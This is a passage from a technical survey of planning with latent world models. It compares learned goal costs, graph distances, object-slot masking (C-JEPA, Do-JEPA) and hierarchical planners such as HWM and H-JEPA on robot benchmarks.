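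Discounting also weakens the signal far from the goal. When the agent is $n$ steps away, one more step should add $\gamma^n$ to the distance. With $\gamma=0.95$, this increase is 0.60 at ten steps but only 0.05 at sixty. Even a perfectly learned discounted distance therefore flattens out, although it still increases with every step away from the goal.

### Learning a separate cost

A separate cost network can measure progress while the encoder and forward model stay as they are. Sommer and Schilling train such a *critic* on recorded data. It takes a latent state and a goal, estimates the remaining travel cost and uses the same directed distance network as many quasimetric methods. Their tests gave CEM either latent distance or the critic, with the same LeWorldModel weights:

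| Task | Latent distance | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 25 steps | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| TwoRoom, 100 steps | 13.3% | 73.0% |
| Cube, 25 steps | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| Cube, 100 steps | 58.0% | 77.7% |
| Reacher, loose tolerance | 98.7% | 88.0% |
| Reacher, tight tolerance | 80.3% | 63.3% |

An arm that does nothing succeeds in 56.0% of the nearer cube tasks and 45.3% of the farther ones, so the critic's gain at 100 steps is larger than it first looks. The critic made planning worse on Reacher, and with PLDM's latent space it did not improve results in TwoRoom at 100 steps (49.3% against 52.0%).

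Sommer and Schilling also replace CEM with RP1, a network that repeatedly revises a plan using the critic's estimate and its gradient. RP1 reached 99.3% of the 100-step TwoRoom goals with 9 rollouts per decision, while CEM with the same critic reached 73.0% with 9,000. However, RP1 needs retraining for every world model and goal distance, and an optimiser trained through a forward model can exploit the model's errors. In the cube task, the model sometimes predicted that a cube would attach to the arm after a missed grasp. Retraining on the planner's failures raised success from 92.7% to 95.0%.

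*Progress-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) trains a directed cost together with the encoder and forward model. The cost from frame $i$ to a later frame $j$ in the same recording should equal $j-i$, the number of steps between them. For frames from different recordings, the cost should exceed a fixed margin, although some of these states may be close. Another loss trains the forward model on five-step predictions, the length CEM uses.

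CEM uses the directed cost in TwoRoom and Reacher, and straight-line distance in the retrained latent space on Push-T and the cube task. Progress-JEPA's success rates, with LeWorldModel's in parentheses, were 100.0% (97.4%) in TwoRoom, 97.0% (96.0%) in Reacher, 86.0% (83.6%) on Push-T and 82.2% (68.0%) on the cube task. The small gain in Reacher depends on scoring the whole predicted path as well as its end. When CEM scored only the end, success in Reacher fell to 74% for Progress-JEPA and 86% for LeWorldModel.

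On Push-T, the cost that tracked time more accurately was worse for planning. The directed cost ranked pairs of frames by their separation in time with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.79 for latent distance. But planning with the directed cost had a success rate of only 69.0%, compared with 86.0% for latent distance in the same model. Most of the extra failures came after the agent had touched the block, when small errors in position and angle determine success. Switching to latent distance near the block raised the success rate only to 77.6%. Bai and Xiong therefore choose the cost by task, and someone with a new task would have to try both.

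*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* uses only the order of frames, not step counts, to learn a cost. It starts the agent near a goal, where the original distance works, and trains a small adapter so that later frames of successful attempts have a lower cost than earlier ones. It then repeats the process from starting positions farther away, planning with the improved cost at each new stage. Success rose from 27 to 49 out of 50 in a two-room environment and from 41 to 48 out of 50 in a U-shaped maze. The method requires a way to detect success and a way to start the agent at chosen distances from the goal, which is easy for a ball on a plane but much harder for a table full of objects.

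### Measuring along the latent surface

If latent states lie on a curved surface and the planner measures straight-line distance, that distance can level off and then shrink even as the distance along the surface keeps growing. Suppose a corridor is encoded as three quarters of a circle of radius 1. From one end, the straight-line distance is 1.41 a third of the way along, 2 at two thirds, and 1.41 at the far end, while the distances along the arc are 1.57, 3.14 and 4.71.

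*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* estimates the distance along the surface with the Neighborhood Graph Cost (NGC). The method encodes a sample of training images and links two of them if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. It computes the shortest path $D_{ij}$ between every pair of nodes in advance. During planning, it connects the predicted end state $q$ and the goal $g$ to their four nearest nodes each and scores the plan by the shortest total:

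$$C(q,g)=\min_{i,j}\big[\|q-v_i\|+D_{ij}+\|v_j-g\|\big].$$

When $q$ and $g$ are already neighbours, NGC uses the straight-line distance between them. It doesn't require training a network. Unlike planners that search a graph for waypoints, NGC uses the graph only to score CEM's candidates.

At the longest distances tested, the paper compares latent distance with NGC, and with a version that keeps the same nodes but measures straight-line distance between them. The figures are success rates in per cent:

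| Task | Latent distance | Same nodes, straight lines | NGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 75 steps | 27.3 | 41.3 | 94.6 |
| Reacher, 100 steps | 80.6 | 82.2 | 100.0 |
| Cube, 100 steps | 34.8 | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| Push-T, 100 steps | 12.8 | 9.8 | 27.9 |

The middle column shows that most of the gain comes from following the graph and little comes from staying close to familiar states. Giving CEM four times as many candidates improved planning with latent distance by at most 3.2 points.

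To separate errors in the cost from errors in prediction, the paper also replaced the forward model with the simulator. The planner then reached 19% of the 75-step TwoRoom goals using latent distance and all of them using NGC. On the cube task at 100 steps, the figures were 38% and 74%. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't make up for a misleading cost, though it does improve planning with NGC, which reached only 50% of the same cube goals with the learned model. Push-T remained hard even with the simulator, with a success rate of 36%.

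Contact is the likely reason. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube can't lift it, but the image looks almost the same as when the gripper is touching the cube and can, so the graph may link the two states. The links also work in both directions, so NGC can't represent a move that the agent can't undo.

### Comparing the repairs

Scores from different papers can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests use different trained models, episodes and planner settings. With ordinary latent distance and CEM, LeWorldModel's success rate in TwoRoom is 76.7% in Fu and Ning's tests, 84.0% in Sommer and Schilling's, 91.4% in the NGC paper and 97.4% in Bai and Xiong's. This spread of 21 points is larger than many of the improvements the papers report.

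The goal distances also differ: NGC's 94.6% is for goals 75 steps away, while the learned step count's 98% is for goals 100 steps away. Wang and colleagues mostly report results from gradient descent, and Destrade and colleagues move the wall between episodes. Improvements over a baseline in the same paper are therefore safer evidence than comparisons across papers. Judged by those improvements, changing the planner's cost function has helped most with distant goals behind walls, while gains on tasks with contact have been smaller and less consistent.

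### Requiring only the right order

A planner that ranks candidates doesn't need exact distances. Wu, Fan and Zhang (2026), in *Order-Consistent Latent Geometry for Reliable Short-Horizon Planning in World Models*, propose a weaker requirement. Take any three latent states $z_s$, $z_t$ and $z_r$ that occur in that order along a shortest route. The route is *order-consistent* if

$$\|z_t-z_r\|\le\|z_s-z_r\| .$$

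Moving forward along a route must never make a later point on it look farther away. This requirement, order consistency, allows the shortest routes to bend in latent space, whereas requiring exact distances would force them all to be straight lines.

How sharp a bend can be follows from a short calculation. Suppose the agent is $r$ units before a corner and the goal is $b$ units beyond it. Let $u$ and $v$ be vectors of length 1 that point from the corner towards the agent and the goal. The squared distance to the goal and its rate of change with $r$ are

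$$F=r^2+b^2-2rb\,(u\cdot v),\qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial r}=2\big(r-b\,(u\cdot v)\big).$$

Walking to the corner reduces $r$, so the distance falls as long as this derivative is positive. If the angle between the two legs is 90 degrees or more, $u\cdot v$ is zero or negative and the distance always falls. If the angle is acute, the distance rises once $r$ is less than $b\,(u\cdot v)$.

With an angle of 60 degrees, $u\cdot v$ is 0.5. Suppose the goal is 1 unit beyond the corner and the agent is 0.4 units before it. A step of 0.1 towards the corner increases the squared distance to the goal from 0.76 to 0.79, while a step of 0.1 backwards reduces it to 0.75. A planner that looks one step ahead therefore goes backwards, even if its predictions are exact.

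Physical distance has this fault in the example of two points on opposite sides of a wall, each 4 units from the only door. The two legs of the route meet at the door at about 14 degrees, so the straight-line distance to the goal rises along 97% of the walk to the door. By contrast, the four junctions around a city block can be order-consistent when placed at the corners of a square. Straight-line distance then understates the walking distance between opposite corners, but the right-angled bends never reverse the order.

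The condition also limits how many routes can meet at one point, because at most $2D$ directions in $D$ dimensions can all be at least 90 degrees apart. Wu and colleagues tested six branches that met at a junction. When the branches formed a hexagon in a plane, a planner that looked only one small step ahead succeeded 60.0% of the time. Adding an unused third dimension did not change the success rate, but pointing the branches both ways along three perpendicular axes raised it to 100%. A planner that looked six steps ahead reached 79.6% with the hexagon, because some of its plans extended past the misleading stretch. Wu and colleagues placed these latent states by hand, so the test confirms the geometry but does not show what trained encoders do.

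Order consistency guarantees only that progress along a shortest route doesn't raise the distance. It doesn't determine how states on unrelated routes rank, and it relies on exact predictions. It also allows the distance to stay constant along a route, so even a collapsed encoder satisfies the inequality, because every distance is zero.

A strict version would be more useful. If there are finitely many states and every step along every shortest route to the goal lowers the distance, an agent that always moves to the neighbour with the lowest distance can't get stuck or return to an earlier state. So it must reach the goal, though perhaps by a long route.

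*Learning Latent Goal Costs* measures how often a trained cost rises when a step shortens the route to the goal. In two-room layouts that the paper's adapter was not trained on, the original latent cost rose on 39.2% of the route-shortening steps near the doorway. With the adapter, the cost rose on 15.6% of them.

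## Causal-JEPA: object-level masking as a stand-in for intervention

LeWorldModel encodes a whole scene as one vector, so its planning cost mixes a block's position with everything else in the image. *Causal-JEPA* (C-JEPA; Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, February 2026) plans with a separate vector for each object. During training, it hides some objects' histories and learns to infer them from the other objects. Nam and colleagues treat this hiding as a stand-in for an intervention, in which someone changes one part of the world and leaves the rest alone.

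### What follows a push and what a push does

Schölkopf and colleagues define *causal representation learning* as the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations such as pixels. For a robot that pushes blocks, the variables should match the things an action can change separately, such as each block's position. A model built on them should stay correct when someone changes one of them, for example by moving the blue block by hand. Konidaris and colleagues divide the state in a similar way, but they derive the factors from skills the robot already has. Causal InfoGAN uses "causal" more loosely, to mean whatever can follow the current observation.

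Predicting what follows an action can differ from predicting what the action would do. Suppose half of a set of identical-looking blocks are hollow and half contain lead. The person who made the recordings knew which were which, and pushed the hollow ones gently and the lead ones hard:

| Push | Moves a hollow block | Moves a lead block | Average in the recordings | Average over all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
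| Gentle | 10 cm | 0 cm | 10 cm | 5 cm |
| Hard | 20 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm | 12.5 cm |

A model that perfectly fits these recordings predicts that a gentle push moves a block farther than a hard one. A planner using this model to move a block a long way therefore chooses the gentle push, although a hard push moves either kind of block farther.

Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, list the conditions under which a prediction from recordings, $P(z'\mid z,a)$, equals the result of setting the action from outside, $P(z'\mid z,do(a))$. An action's recorded outcome must match the outcome that setting the action would have produced, and every action must have some chance of occurring in every state. The actions must also be random, or at least nothing missing from the latent state may influence both the action and its outcome. The hidden weight violates the last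 condition. Adding weight to the latent state would fix this, but the recordings would still contain no hard push on a hollow block.

### Hiding an object's history

C-JEPA uses a frozen encoder, VideoSAUR, that turns each image into a fixed number of *slots*, vectors that each ideally describe one object. The slots compete for parts of the image through a method called Slot Attention. VideoSAUR builds them from DINOv2 features, which the patch-based planner DINO-WM also uses. C-JEPA's own training involves no reconstruction, but VideoSAUR's includes a loss for reconstructing the DINOv2 features.

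Let $z^i_\tau$ be slot $i$ at time $\tau$. Training then works as follows:

1. The encoder computes the slots for a short history of frames, from $t_0$ to the present time $t$.
2. The method picks a random set $M$ of slots and hides them in every frame except the first. It keeps the first because slots have no fixed order, so the model needs to know which object is missing.
3. A transformer receives the visible slots, the actions and the robot's readings of its own position and speed. It predicts the hidden slots and all the slots in future frames.

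The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i\in M}\;\sum_{t_0<\tau\le t}\|\hat z^i_\tau-z^i_\tau\|^2+\sum_{i}\sum_{\tau>t}\|\hat z^i_\tau-z^i_\tau\|^2\Big].$$

The second sum is ordinary prediction. The encoder can't collapse because it is frozen, and during planning the model sees the full history.

Causal-JEPA hides a whole object because partial hiding allows shortcuts. If a ball rolls at constant speed and training hides only its position at step 2, the model can place it halfway between its positions at steps 1 and 3. Hiding patches of an image has the same weakness, because neighbouring patches usually show the rest of the same object. If the model is instead given only the ball's first position, and another ball later hits it, the best clue to where the first ball went is the other ball's path.

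Nam and colleagues support this with a theorem. Let $Y$ be a hidden slot, $X$ everything the model can see, and $m(X)=\mathbb E[Y\mid X]$ the average value of $Y$ given $X$. Any predictor $h$ has an expected error of

$$\mathbb E\|Y-h(X)\|^2=\mathbb E\|Y-m(X)\|^2+\mathbb E\|m(X)-h(X)\|^2 .$$

The predictor can reduce only the second term, which is zero when $h=m$. A model that ignores information that $m$ depends on therefore can't reach the lowest loss. This is true of any regression, though, and the useful information need not come from an interaction. In a pushing task, for example, the robot's position readings reveal where a hidden pusher is.

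### Questions about collisions

CLEVRER is a set of synthetic videos of colliding objects, with questions about each video. Some questions are counterfactual, such as what would have happened if one object had been absent. Nam and colleagues encoded each scene as seven slots, used C-JEPA to extend each video from 128 frames to 160, and trained a separate network to answer the questions from the slots.

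Hiding four of the seven slots during training raised accuracy on counterfactual questions from 47.68% without hiding to 68.81%, and accuracy on all questions from 82.79% to 89.40%. The right number of slots to hide depends on the encoder. With a different slot encoder, SAVi, hiding two slots raised counterfactual accuracy from 41.10% to 60.19%, but hiding four lowered it to 34.06%.

C-JEPA never simulates the video with the object removed. The network that answers questions about such removals is trained on the correct answers, so the gain shows that the predicted slots contain more useful information. This is weaker evidence than a correct simulation would be.

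C-JEPA's advantage is larger when the predictors are trained without reconstructing images. SlotFormer, an earlier slot-based predictor, scored 47.29% on the counterfactual questions with an image-reconstruction loss and 11.10% without it. However, both SlotFormer and the version of C-JEPA that scored 60.19% used slots from SAVi, which learns by reconstructing images.

### Planning with six tokens

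Nam and colleagues tested planning on Push-T, a block-pushing task, with goals 25 steps away. C-JEPA encodes the goal image as slots, and CEM searches for actions whose predicted slots end up close to the goal slots.

| Model | Tokens × numbers per token | Success | Time for 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 196 × 384 | 91.33% | 5,763 s |
| Slots with DINO-WM's predictor | 6 × 128 | 60.67% | – |
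| C-JEPA without hiding | 6 × 128 | 76.00% | – |
| C-JEPA, hiding one slot | 6 × 128 | 88.67% | 673 s |

C-JEPA's input has 768 numbers per time step, about 1% of DINO-WM's 75,264, and planning was more than eight times faster. Their success rates differ by the equivalent of four episodes in 150. However, the speed comes from the small latent state, and a latent state can be small without being divided into objects. LeWorldModel uses a single vector of 192 numbers, and Maes and colleagues reported 96.0% success with it on Push-T.

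### Does hiding objects teach interactions?

The evidence that whole objects need to be hidden is mixed. Nam and colleagues also tried hiding slots at scattered moments, which still lets the model use the shortcut of interpolating an object's path. With a quarter of the slots hidden, scattered hiding reached 84.67% success on Push-T, compared with 88.67% for hiding whole objects. With half hidden, scattered hiding did slightly better, at 84.00% against 82.67%. On CLEVRER's counterfactual questions, the two methods scored about the same when the most slots were hidden (68.88% and 68.81%).

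In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the Push-T gain. They replaced VideoSAUR, whose slots often split an object or mix it with the background, with an encoder that separates objects more cleanly. With no objects hidden and no readings of the robot's position, the new model succeeded 84.7% of the time, about the same as the full C-JEPA method with VideoSAUR (85.3%). Hiding objects helped only when the model used VideoSAUR and also received the position readings, raising success from 73.3% to 85.3%. Without the readings, hiding objects lowered success with both encoders.

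Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that the model was probably using the readings as a shortcut. For Push-T, this seems more likely than Nam and colleagues' explanation, since learning about visible interactions should also help without the readings. The shortcut can't explain the CLEVRER gain, because those videos have no robot.

Further tests checked whether the models still worked when parts of the scene changed. The slot model was the most robust to changes in the objects' appearance, but DINO-WM was nearly as robust, so most of the benefit probably came from the pretrained image features the two models share. Every model failed when the objects changed shape, which also changes how they move on contact.

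### Hiding a block doesn't move it

Resani and Shi (2026) object in *Do-JEPA* that hiding part of a scene changes the model's input but not the world. Whichever slots C-JEPA hides, the recordings of hollow and lead blocks still contain no example of a hard push on a hollow block.

The objects that help the model fill in a hidden history may be effects rather than causes. If a hidden red block hits a blue one, the model can infer where the red block went from the blue block's later movement, even though the blue block didn't cause the red one to move. Nam and colleagues acknowledge this and say that C-JEPA doesn't identify causal variables. They use "causal" to mean that past states predict future ones in a way that stays stable when training hides objects.

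More recordings of the same kind would not solve the problem, because no method can learn causal variables from pixels by observation alone. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* and prove that, under mild assumptions, pairs of observations from before and after random interventions are enough, even if nobody records what the interventions were.

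### Do-JEPA: running the same moment twice

Do-JEPA (September 2026) intervenes in a simulator. It saves the simulator's complete state and starts two runs from that moment. In the first, the robot takes an action $a$. In the second, it takes a reference action $a_\varnothing$, which is usually to do nothing. The action's effect is the difference between the two encoded results:

$$\Delta z=z^{a}-z^{a_\varnothing},\qquad \mathcal L_\Delta=\|\widehat{\Delta z}-\Delta z\|^2 .$$

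Suppose the robot pushes a red block while a blue one is already sliding. The blue block slides 3 cm with or without the push, so its movement cancels out when the two runs are compared. A model trained only on recordings could attribute that movement to the push. Further losses use the same pairs of runs to teach the model which object the action affects first, how the effect spreads, and what stays unchanged.

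The pairs still have to include the right actions. If the simulator only applies hard pushes to lead blocks, the measured effect of a hard push is still 5 cm.

Resani and Shi first tested this in an artificial system of four objects in a ring, where each object could affect the next. Three irrelevant variables were correlated with the action during training, and the test reversed the correlation. A model that had to assign each action to one variable chose an irrelevant one every time. With the loss for the first object affected, it found the right object in 99.95% of cases, although they also changed another setting that may have helped. A loss based on the order in which objects respond improved detection of the links between them from 0.624 to 0.975, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

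The order in which objects respond is visible only if the frames are close enough in time. If A moves B and B moves C between two frames, the result looks the same as if A had moved both.

For images, the fair comparison is with a control that trains on both runs as ordinary examples and never subtracts them. When Resani and Shi fine-tuned LeWorldModel on Push-T, the effect loss lowered the error in predicted latent effects by 28.4% relative to this control. They also tested Do-JEPA on C-JEPA's own slots, with a pattern in the image border that was a misleading clue at test time:

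| Training method | Error in block position | Error in predicted effect, when the block moves |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding objects, as in C-JEPA | 39.0 pixels | 20.3 pixels |
| Control with the same data as Do-JEPA | 24.9 pixels | 16.8 pixels |
| Do-JEPA | 27.2 pixels | 17.9 pixels |

Do-JEPA beat hiding on both measures, but the control did better still. The improvement over hiding therefore comes from the extra data, which included second runs and copies of the images with a different border, not from Do-JEPA's losses. Do-JEPA was, however, better than the control at detecting whether the block would move at all.

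Better predictions of effects didn't produce better plans. Fine-tuning all of LeWorldModel with the effect loss cut Push-T success from 94% to 54%, and the control fell to 58%. Adding a small component while leaving the original weights unchanged avoided this drop, with 87.7% success over 600 episodes against 87.8% for the original model. The method also needs a simulator that can return to an exact earlier state, which a real robot can't do.

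### What would count as identification

Kori and Russo ask whether two models that explain the same data can still disagree. Two models can make the same predictions even if one puts the red block in slot 1 and the other puts it in slot 2, so requiring them to be identical would be too strict. A model is *identifiable up to equivalence* if all the models that fit the data differ only in ways that don't affect the intended use.

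Which differences between models are harmless depends on the part of the model. Slots may change order, and under the assumptions of earlier theorems their contents may change by an invertible linear map and a shift. A causal graph learned from observation alone may be any graph that implies the same statistical independences. That is too weak for choosing actions, because "A affects B" and "B affects A" imply the same independences, but changing A changes B only in the first case. For planning, the models must therefore also predict the same effects for each action and assign the same desirability to each outcome.

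C-JEPA's planner has a further problem because it scores plans by squared distance between slots. Stretching one coordinate of a slot doesn't change which variables the slot represents, but it can reverse which of two plans looks closer to the goal, as in Sommer and Schilling's proof. The planning cost could therefore be wrong even if the slots were proven to be the true causal variables.

There is no proof that C-JEPA's encoder finds the right variables. Its theorem can't show this because it assumes that each slot already describes one coherent object. Do-JEPA uses paired data like that in Brehmer and colleagues' proof, but Resani and Shi don't claim to identify the underlying mechanisms.

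### Stable objects and comparable goals

C-JEPA assumes that the scene divides into stable objects, that the encoder finds them, and that the planner can compare the present scene with the goal object by object. Slot Attention guarantees none of this, because a slot may cover several objects, part of one, or the background, as Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Slot-JEPA*. Nazirjonov and colleagues found that success on Push-T correlated strongly (0.96) with how well the slots separated the objects, until better slots made little further difference.

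Comparing a prediction with a goal also requires knowing which slots correspond. C-JEPA uses Hungarian matching, which chooses the pairing of predicted and goal slots with the smallest total distance. This can pair the wrong objects. Suppose each slot holds a colour and a position, written (colour, position), with the red block at (0, 0) and the blue one at (1, 4). The goal is for them to swap positions, so the goal slots are (0, 4) for red and (1, 0) for blue. Matching each block with its own goal gives a total squared distance of $16+16=32$. Matching each with the other's goal gives only $1+1=2$, so the planner scores the task as almost finished before either block has moved.

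*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) shows that such matching can fail badly during training. In an environment with three similar balls, success was 76.8% without matching and 1.7% when Hungarian matching paired objects in every frame. The paper used matching to set training targets, so this isn't a direct test of C-JEPA's planner.

*GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026) trains each numbered slot to pick out similar content in every image, so the planner can compare slots with the same number instead of matching them first. The encoder and forward model learn together from pixels, without reconstruction or a pretrained encoder. On LeWorldModel's four tasks, planning with slots succeeded 92.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.1% for planning with a single scene vector from the same model. The gap was largest on the cube task, at 92.0% against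 71.3%.

A version of GOLeWM that learned its slots by reconstructing images averaged 82.3%. GOLeWM hides no objects during training, so these results are evidence for comparing goals object by object, but not for masking. The tasks also suit fixed slots, because the same few objects appear in every scene. A bending rope or a pile of sand has no obvious division into parts.

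## Hierarchical latent planning with learned macro-actions

Splitting a scene into objects shrinks the latent state but doesn't shorten the plan. A *flat* planner chooses every motor command separately, so it has far more plans to search when the goal is farther away. With 4 possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are $4^{20}$ possible plans, or about 1.1 trillion. If the planner instead chooses among 4 *macro-actions*, each of which sets the next four steps, it makes only five choices and has $4^5=1{,}024$ possible plans.

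The smaller search considers only 4 of the $4^4=256$ possible four-step sequences. If getting through a door requires one of the other 252, the planner can't find it.

Long plans also accumulate prediction errors, which Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, bound with a short argument. Suppose the forward model adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and each step also multiplies any existing error by at most $L$. After $h$ steps the error is at most

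$$\epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{h-1}).$$

With $L=1.1$, sixteen steps can produce an error 36 times as large as $\epsilon$. A model that covers the same distance in one long step makes only one error, although it is larger than the error of a single short step. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares the two approaches on videos of real robots. Short steps were more accurate up to about one second ahead, but a single long step was more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds.

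### HWM: two time scales in one latent space

That paper's system, HWM, adds a second, high-level forward model to an existing latent planner. An *action encoder* compresses the motor commands between two recorded moments into a short vector, the macro-action. The high-level model learns to predict the later latent state from the earlier one and this vector, and its prediction error also trains the action encoder.

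CEM searches for macro-actions whose predicted end state is close to the goal. The first predicted state on the way becomes a subgoal, and the original low-level planner searches for motor commands that reach it. The robot executes the first few commands, and then both levels replan. Both levels use the same encoder, so the low-level planner can compare its predictions directly with the subgoal.

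The clearest result comes from a real Franka robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, given only a photograph of the finished scene. The gripper first has to go to the object, which can take it farther from its position in the photograph. The flat V-JEPA 2-AC planner never succeeded. With HWM, the arm succeeded in 70% of 50 trials with a cup and 60% of 50 trials with a box. When people gave the flat planner an extra photograph of the moment of grasping, it reached 80% with each object. Its forward model was therefore good enough for the task, but the planner lacked an intermediate target.

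In simulation, HWM raised the success rate from 17% to 61% on Push-T with goals 75 steps away, and from 44% to 83% in the hardest unfamiliar mazes. The gain in the mazes may be smaller, because the flat planner reaches 63% at the same difficulty in the paper's comparison of model sizes. HWM matched or beat the flat planners with as little as a third of the planning time.

When the high-level planner searched over raw commands instead of compressed macro-actions, success in the hardest mazes fell from 83% to 37%. On the Franka arm, macro-actions of four numbers worked best. With more numbers, the high-level plans still made sense, but the low-level planner had more trouble reaching their subgoals.

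### H-JEPA: a latent space for each level

An encoding that records the angle of every leg is useful for making a robot walk, but distances in that encoding are less useful for judging how far the robot is from the other end of a maze. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026) therefore gives each level its own encoder as well as its own forward model.

Level 1 is LeWorldModel, whose predictions each cover 5 environment steps. Every level above doubles the stride, to 10, 20 and 40 steps. Level $\ell$ encodes every second latent state from the level below and compresses the two actions in between:

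$$z^{(\ell)}_t=E^{(\ell)}\big(z^{(\ell-1)}_{2t}\big),\qquad a^{(\ell)}_t=A^{(\ell)}\big(a^{(\ell-1)}_{2t},\,a^{(\ell-1)}_{2t+1}\big).$$

Above level 1, each macro-action has four numbers in the simulated tasks. All levels train together on the sum of their losses,

$$\mathcal L=\sum_\ell\Big[\big\|F^{(\ell)}(z^{(\ell)}_t,a^{(\ell)}_t)-z^{(\ell)}_{t+1}\big\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z^{(\ell)})\Big],$$

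where $F^{(\ell)}$ is the forward model, which also receives a few earlier states. SIGReg prevents collapse at every level, as in LeWorldModel, and no level has a decoder.

Predicting over a longer stride changes what information an encoder keeps. A four-legged robot's joints swing back and forth many times while its body crosses a maze, so their angles are hard to predict 20 steps ahead, and an encoder can lower its prediction error by dropping them. Zhang and colleagues found that higher levels lost the leg pose but kept the robot's position. On Push-T and the cube task, where everything changes at similar speeds, higher levels dropped very little.

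Planning starts at the top level, which searches for macro-actions that end near the encoded goal. Its first predicted state becomes the subgoal for the level below. That level looks two of its own steps ahead and minimises

$$\big\|E^{(\ell+1)}(\hat z^{(\ell)}_2)-\hat z^{(\ell+1)}_1\big\|^2 .$$

The upper encoder converts the lower level's prediction before the comparison, so details the upper level drops hardly affect the cost. A subgoal can then specify a place in the maze without specifying the leg movements. The robot executes 10 environment steps before all levels replan.

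For the four-legged robot, a flat plan in these tests starts with 23 blocks of 5 actions, each with 8 motor torques, or 920 numbers to optimise together. With three levels, the top search has 20 numbers, the middle one 8 and the bottom one 80. The figures below are success rates in per cent on 50 tasks, averaged over three training runs:

| Task | Flat LeWorldModel | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
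|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 18.0 | 39.3 | 73.3 | 63.3 |
| Four rooms with a distractor | 40.7 | 81.3 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| Cube | 32.0 | 47.3 | 60.0 | 55.3 |
| Push-T | 40.0 | 45.3 | 17.3 | 0.7 |

On the first three tasks, each added level up to the third improved success and reduced the planner's computation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that short recordings caused the problem on Push-T. A four-level model needs clips of at least 121 steps, so it had only 14% as many training clips as the flat model.

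HWM, run with the same data and settings, beat the flat planner on all four tasks, so dividing a plan into shorter stages helps even in a single latent space. Separate latent spaces helped most in the maze, where three-level H-JEPA had nearly twice HWM's success rate. The two did about equally well with four rooms and on Push-T.

Another test kept flat planning and changed only the space in which the planner measured distance to the goal. With four rooms, measuring distance at level 3 of the three-level model instead of level 1 raised success from 43.3% to 71.3%, while full hierarchical planning reached 96.0%. In the maze, better distances helped little without subgoals. The flat planner reached only 22.0% with the best higher-level distance in the three-level model, compared with 73.3% for the full hierarchy.

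Zhang and colleagues trained H-JEPA on videos of real robots and compared its plans with the recorded movements, but unlike HWM, it has not controlled a real robot. Because the scenery differed between recordings, they had to add an action-prediction loss to stop the encoder from representing the scenery instead of the arm.

### Jumpy world models: planning over policies

H-JEPA builds its macro-actions from motor commands, whereas *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) uses trained policies that each move the agent toward a given state. The planner searches for a good sequence of these policies, such as one that moves the agent toward $z_1$, then $z_2$, then the goal.

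To compare sequences, they train a *jumpy world model*, which predicts where a policy will have taken the agent after a random number of steps. The jump ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$, so it averages 50 steps when $\gamma=0.98$ and 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. If $m_\gamma$ is the distribution of end states and $P$ the distribution of the next state, then

$$m_\gamma(\cdot\mid s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[m_\gamma(\cdot\mid s',a')\big].$$

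The jump either ends after one step or continues from the next state $s'$ as if it had just begun. The model can therefore learn long jumps from single recorded steps, even for policies that weren't used to collect the data.

The model generates hundreds of subgoal sequences. For each one, the planner samples an end state for the first policy, then an end state for the second policy starting from there, and so on. It scores the sequence by a weighted sum of the rewards in these end states. With an overall discount of 0.995 and a first jump that averages 50 steps, the first of two policies gets a weight of $(1-0.995)/(1-0.98)=0.25$ and the second gets 0.75. The agent starts following the best sequence and replans along the way.

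Farebrother and colleagues tested this on OGBench. With their best navigation policy, planning raised success in the giant ant maze from 42% to 79%. With four cubes to arrange, a simple imitation policy never succeeded on its own but reached 76% with planning. The same kind of policy reached only 3% in the giant maze even with planning, so planning can't always make up for weak policies. Averaged over policies and long tasks, planning over policies did 201% better in relative terms than planning individual actions, and 89% better than picking one policy and keeping it.

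These experiments used the simulator's numerical states. Farebrother and colleagues leave learned latent spaces to future work, so their results support planning over policies but don't show that it works from images.

### What macro-actions lack compared with options

Options, the skills from which Konidaris and colleagues built their symbols, come with more information about when they work:

| | Option | H-JEPA macro-action | Policy in a jumpy model |
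|---|---|---|---|
| Where it can start | In its initiation set | Anywhere | Anywhere |
| When it stops | Depends on the state reached | After a fixed number of steps | With a fixed probability at each step |
| Check before the next one | Every possible end state must allow it | None | Simulates it from sampled end states |

In the earlier corridor example, the test for options rejects Dash followed by Enter because some dashes stop short of where the door opens. A jumpy model would sample the stopping points and correctly estimate the plan's chance of success at 80%. A high-level model that treats Dash as one macro-action and is trained with squared error would instead predict the average stopping point, where the door opens, so the planner would estimate the chance at 100%.

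A jumpy model also predicts what a policy will actually do. If the policy heading for $z_1$ gets stuck behind a wall, the sampled end states lie behind the wall and the plan scores badly. By contrast, the high-level search in HWM and H-JEPA assumes that the level below can produce the predicted state.

### When the level below can't reach the subgoal

Hierarchical latent planning assumes that distances at each level rank progress correctly over that level's time scale, and that the level below can reach every subgoal it receives.

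Zhang and colleagues tested the ranking on expert trajectories by measuring how steadily the distance fell over time, where a score of 1 means it always fell. Level-1 distance to the final goal scored between 0.48 and 0.75 on the four tasks, while distance to the next subgoal scored between 0.89 and 1.00. But a distance with a high score doesn't necessarily work well for planning. On the cube task, level-2 distance to the goal scored 1.00, but using it for flat planning lowered success from 24.0% to 13.3%. Expert trajectories may be too easy a test, since a planner also has to rank the failed grasps that experts avoid.

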